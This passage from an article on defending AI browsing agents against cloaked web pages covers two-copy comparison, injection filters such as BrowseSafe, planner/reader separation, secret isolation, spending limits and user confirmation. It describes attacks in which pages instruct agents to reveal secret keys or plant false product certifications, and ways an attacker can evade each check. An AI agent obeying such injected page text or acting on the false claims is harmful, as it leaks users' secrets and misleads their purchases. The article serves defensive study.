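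The signature covers only the agent's request, so it doesn't commit the site to sending everyone the same page or prove what the site sent. The IETF's signature standard also lets servers sign their replies, which would give an agent's user that proof, but a dishonest site has no reason to sign them.

### Fetching a second copy as a browser

Chen and colleagues recommend that answer engines, which are chatbots that search the web, also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text found only in the copy served to the chatbot. This comparison would have revealed the bank's sponsored text that prompted the recommendation.

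To check for cloaking, an on-demand fetcher could request the page under its own name. A separate program would request it in an ordinary browser from an unrelated network, without the fetcher's name or signature. Software would then extract the text of both copies and mark every sentence that appears in only one. The chatbot could ignore the marked sentences, treat them with suspicion or tell the user about them.

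Comparing in both directions matters, because a check that flagged only the agent's extra sentences would miss anything the site had removed.

The second request has to look like a person's, but this is easier than making an agent blend in, because the browser only opens one page and gives the site little behaviour to examine. A careful attacker could still notice that a browser always arrives a few seconds after an agent and send the browser the cloaked page too, so the two copies would match. Varying the delay and the IP address would make the visits harder to connect, which matters most on obscure pages that few people open.

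### Requests, delays and false alarms

Fetching one extra copy of each page for comparison doubles the number of requests. Pages also change between loads for ordinary reasons, and allowing for that takes a second browser copy, which brings the total to three requests per page. An agent that read 50 pages would make 150 requests, some of them in a full browser, while its user waited.

The extra browser copy reduces false alarms. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, an agent that read one page on each of 50 sites would get up to 3.6 false alarms with a crude two-copy comparison and about 0.45 with their full method. The true figures would be a little lower, because the survey counted a site if any of up to three pages raised an alarm.

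Real differences are also uncommon. At the survey's rates, fewer than one of the agent's 50 sites would change a page specifically for an AI name, and many of those changes are harmless. If the agent warned the user about every difference, most warnings would be wrong or unimportant, and people would soon ignore them.

It may be more practical to check only the parts of the page that the chatbot uses. The chatbot could draft its answer, list the few sentences the answer depends on, and look for those in a browser's copy of the page. A rotating headline wouldn't matter unless the answer relied on it. The check could also catch a single altered price, which a comparison of whole pages tends to miss. It wouldn't reveal products that the site had left out of the chatbot's copy, and nobody appears to have tested it on cloaked pages.

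### Logged-in pages and undeclared visits

A second copy is much less useful behind a login. The browser fetching it gets only a login form unless it uses the user's account, in which case the site can link the two visits and the user has to trust another program with access. Fetching some pages twice could also cause trouble, for instance by submitting a form again. This method would therefore be least useful for browsing agents that shop or manage accounts and most useful for fetchers that read public pages.

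The method also requires an agent's maker to do something that sites object to. A company that promises to identify its fetcher would be sending a second automated visitor that claims to be a browser. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing something similar to read pages that sites had refused to its declared bots, whereas a comparison needs only pages that the site has already agreed to serve.

A vendor could make that difference a rule by never sending the browser to a page that had refused its declared fetcher, using the second copy only for comparison, and announcing that it makes such checks. Google's researchers set a precedent when they used home and mobile connections to look for pages that cloaked against its crawler. Some site owners would still object to any undeclared automated visit, and the vendor would have to tolerate their objections or leave their pages unchecked.

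An extension in the user's own browser could avoid this conflict by comparing each cited page the user opens with the copy the agent saved. This needs no extra request or disguise, because a person really is visiting the page. But it would check only the pages that users open, and most users open only a few.

### Filters on the text an agent receives

Other measures can limit the damage when an agent has received a cloaked page and nobody has noticed, such as a filter that checks text before the model reads it. Zychlinski suggests removing HTML tags and hidden elements and using markers to separate the page's text from the agent's instructions. A cloaking site can get past these steps by putting its instructions in ordinary visible text.

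A trained filter can also look for instructions in the visible text. *BrowseSafe*, by Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University, describes one built for browsing agents. The team created 14,719 sample web pages, some with malicious instructions and some with harmless text that resembles them, and trained a language model to tell the two apart. The model had an F1 score of about 0.90 on pages kept for testing.

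At that score, the filter made about 22 mistakes for every 100 attacks it caught, counting missed attacks and false alarms together. It can stop many attacks, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone. Perplexity has also released the model publicly, so an attacker can test different wordings against a copy.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on the real web, where injected instructions are much rarer than in a test set. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every eight pages with an injection. Agents may meet hostile pages more often than that, but a filter still has to handle a doubtful page without ruining the user's task, for example by removing one paragraph.

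### Separating the planner from the reader

Zychlinski also proposes splitting the agent into two models, a planner and a reader. The planner takes the user's request, decides what to do and has access to the more powerful tools. The reader opens web pages in an isolated environment with few permissions and returns structured data to the planner instead of the page's text.

In the water-filter jug example, the planner would ask the reader for the product's name, its price, and whether a laboratory has certified it. If the page contains an instruction to print a secret key, the reader may be fooled, but it has no key and no command line. The planner might have both, but it receives only a name, a number and a yes or no.

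The protection depends on keeping the answers that narrow. If the reader can return a free-text summary, it can pass on the attacker's instruction. Even the product's name could contain an instruction if the planner accepted text of any length. Many tasks also don't fit into a form. For example, a user who wants an agent to follow a software installation guide needs the planner to act on what the page recommends. Zychlinski doesn't test how well the split works for such tasks.

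### Limits on secrets and actions

The false authentication step in Zychlinski's test worked because the coding agent could read secrets stored on the user's computer. The agent's owner could guard against this by running it in an environment without those secrets, or by allowing it to contact only approved addresses.

Some products let an agent use a secret without seeing it. Constantin reports that Meta says Muse has no access to users' passwords or payment details, which stay in secure storage, but that Amazon says the agent appears to capture and store customers' credentials. If the storage works as Meta describes, a malicious page can't get the model to type out a password. It might still get the model to place an order using the stored details, so the agent also needs limits on what it can buy and how much it can spend.

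Asking the user to confirm an action can stop an unwanted purchase or message before it goes through. This works best when the payment or email system supplies the recipient and amount, because the agent's description may be based on the altered page. Confirmation can't protect information the agent has already disclosed, and people who confirm dozens of routine steps may stop reading the prompts.

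The table shows what each measure can do when the agent has already received the cloaked page.

| Measure | Harm it can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on received text | Many malicious instructions, before the model reads them | Unfamiliar wording and false statements |
| Separate planner and reader | Instructions that try to take over the agent's tools | False values in the expected fields |
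| No access to secrets | Theft of passwords and keys | Misuse of permissions that the agent still has |
| Limits on actions | Large payments and contact with unapproved addresses | Harmful actions within the limits |
| User confirmation | Purchases and messages that the user recognises as wrong | Actions that look reasonable |

### Why a plausible false fact survives

A false certificate for the jug would pass all five. It contains no instruction for the filter to find. The reader reports "certified: yes" in the correct field. Recommending a jug requires no password or unusual permission, and a user who approves the purchase sees a real shop and a price of $49.

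These measures control what a page can make an agent do, but they don't show whether a laboratory really certified the product. To check that, the agent needs a source the manufacturer doesn't control, such as the laboratory's own list of certified products. Comparing two copies of the page would expose a claim the manufacturer makes only to agents, but the copies would match if the same false claim were also on the public page.
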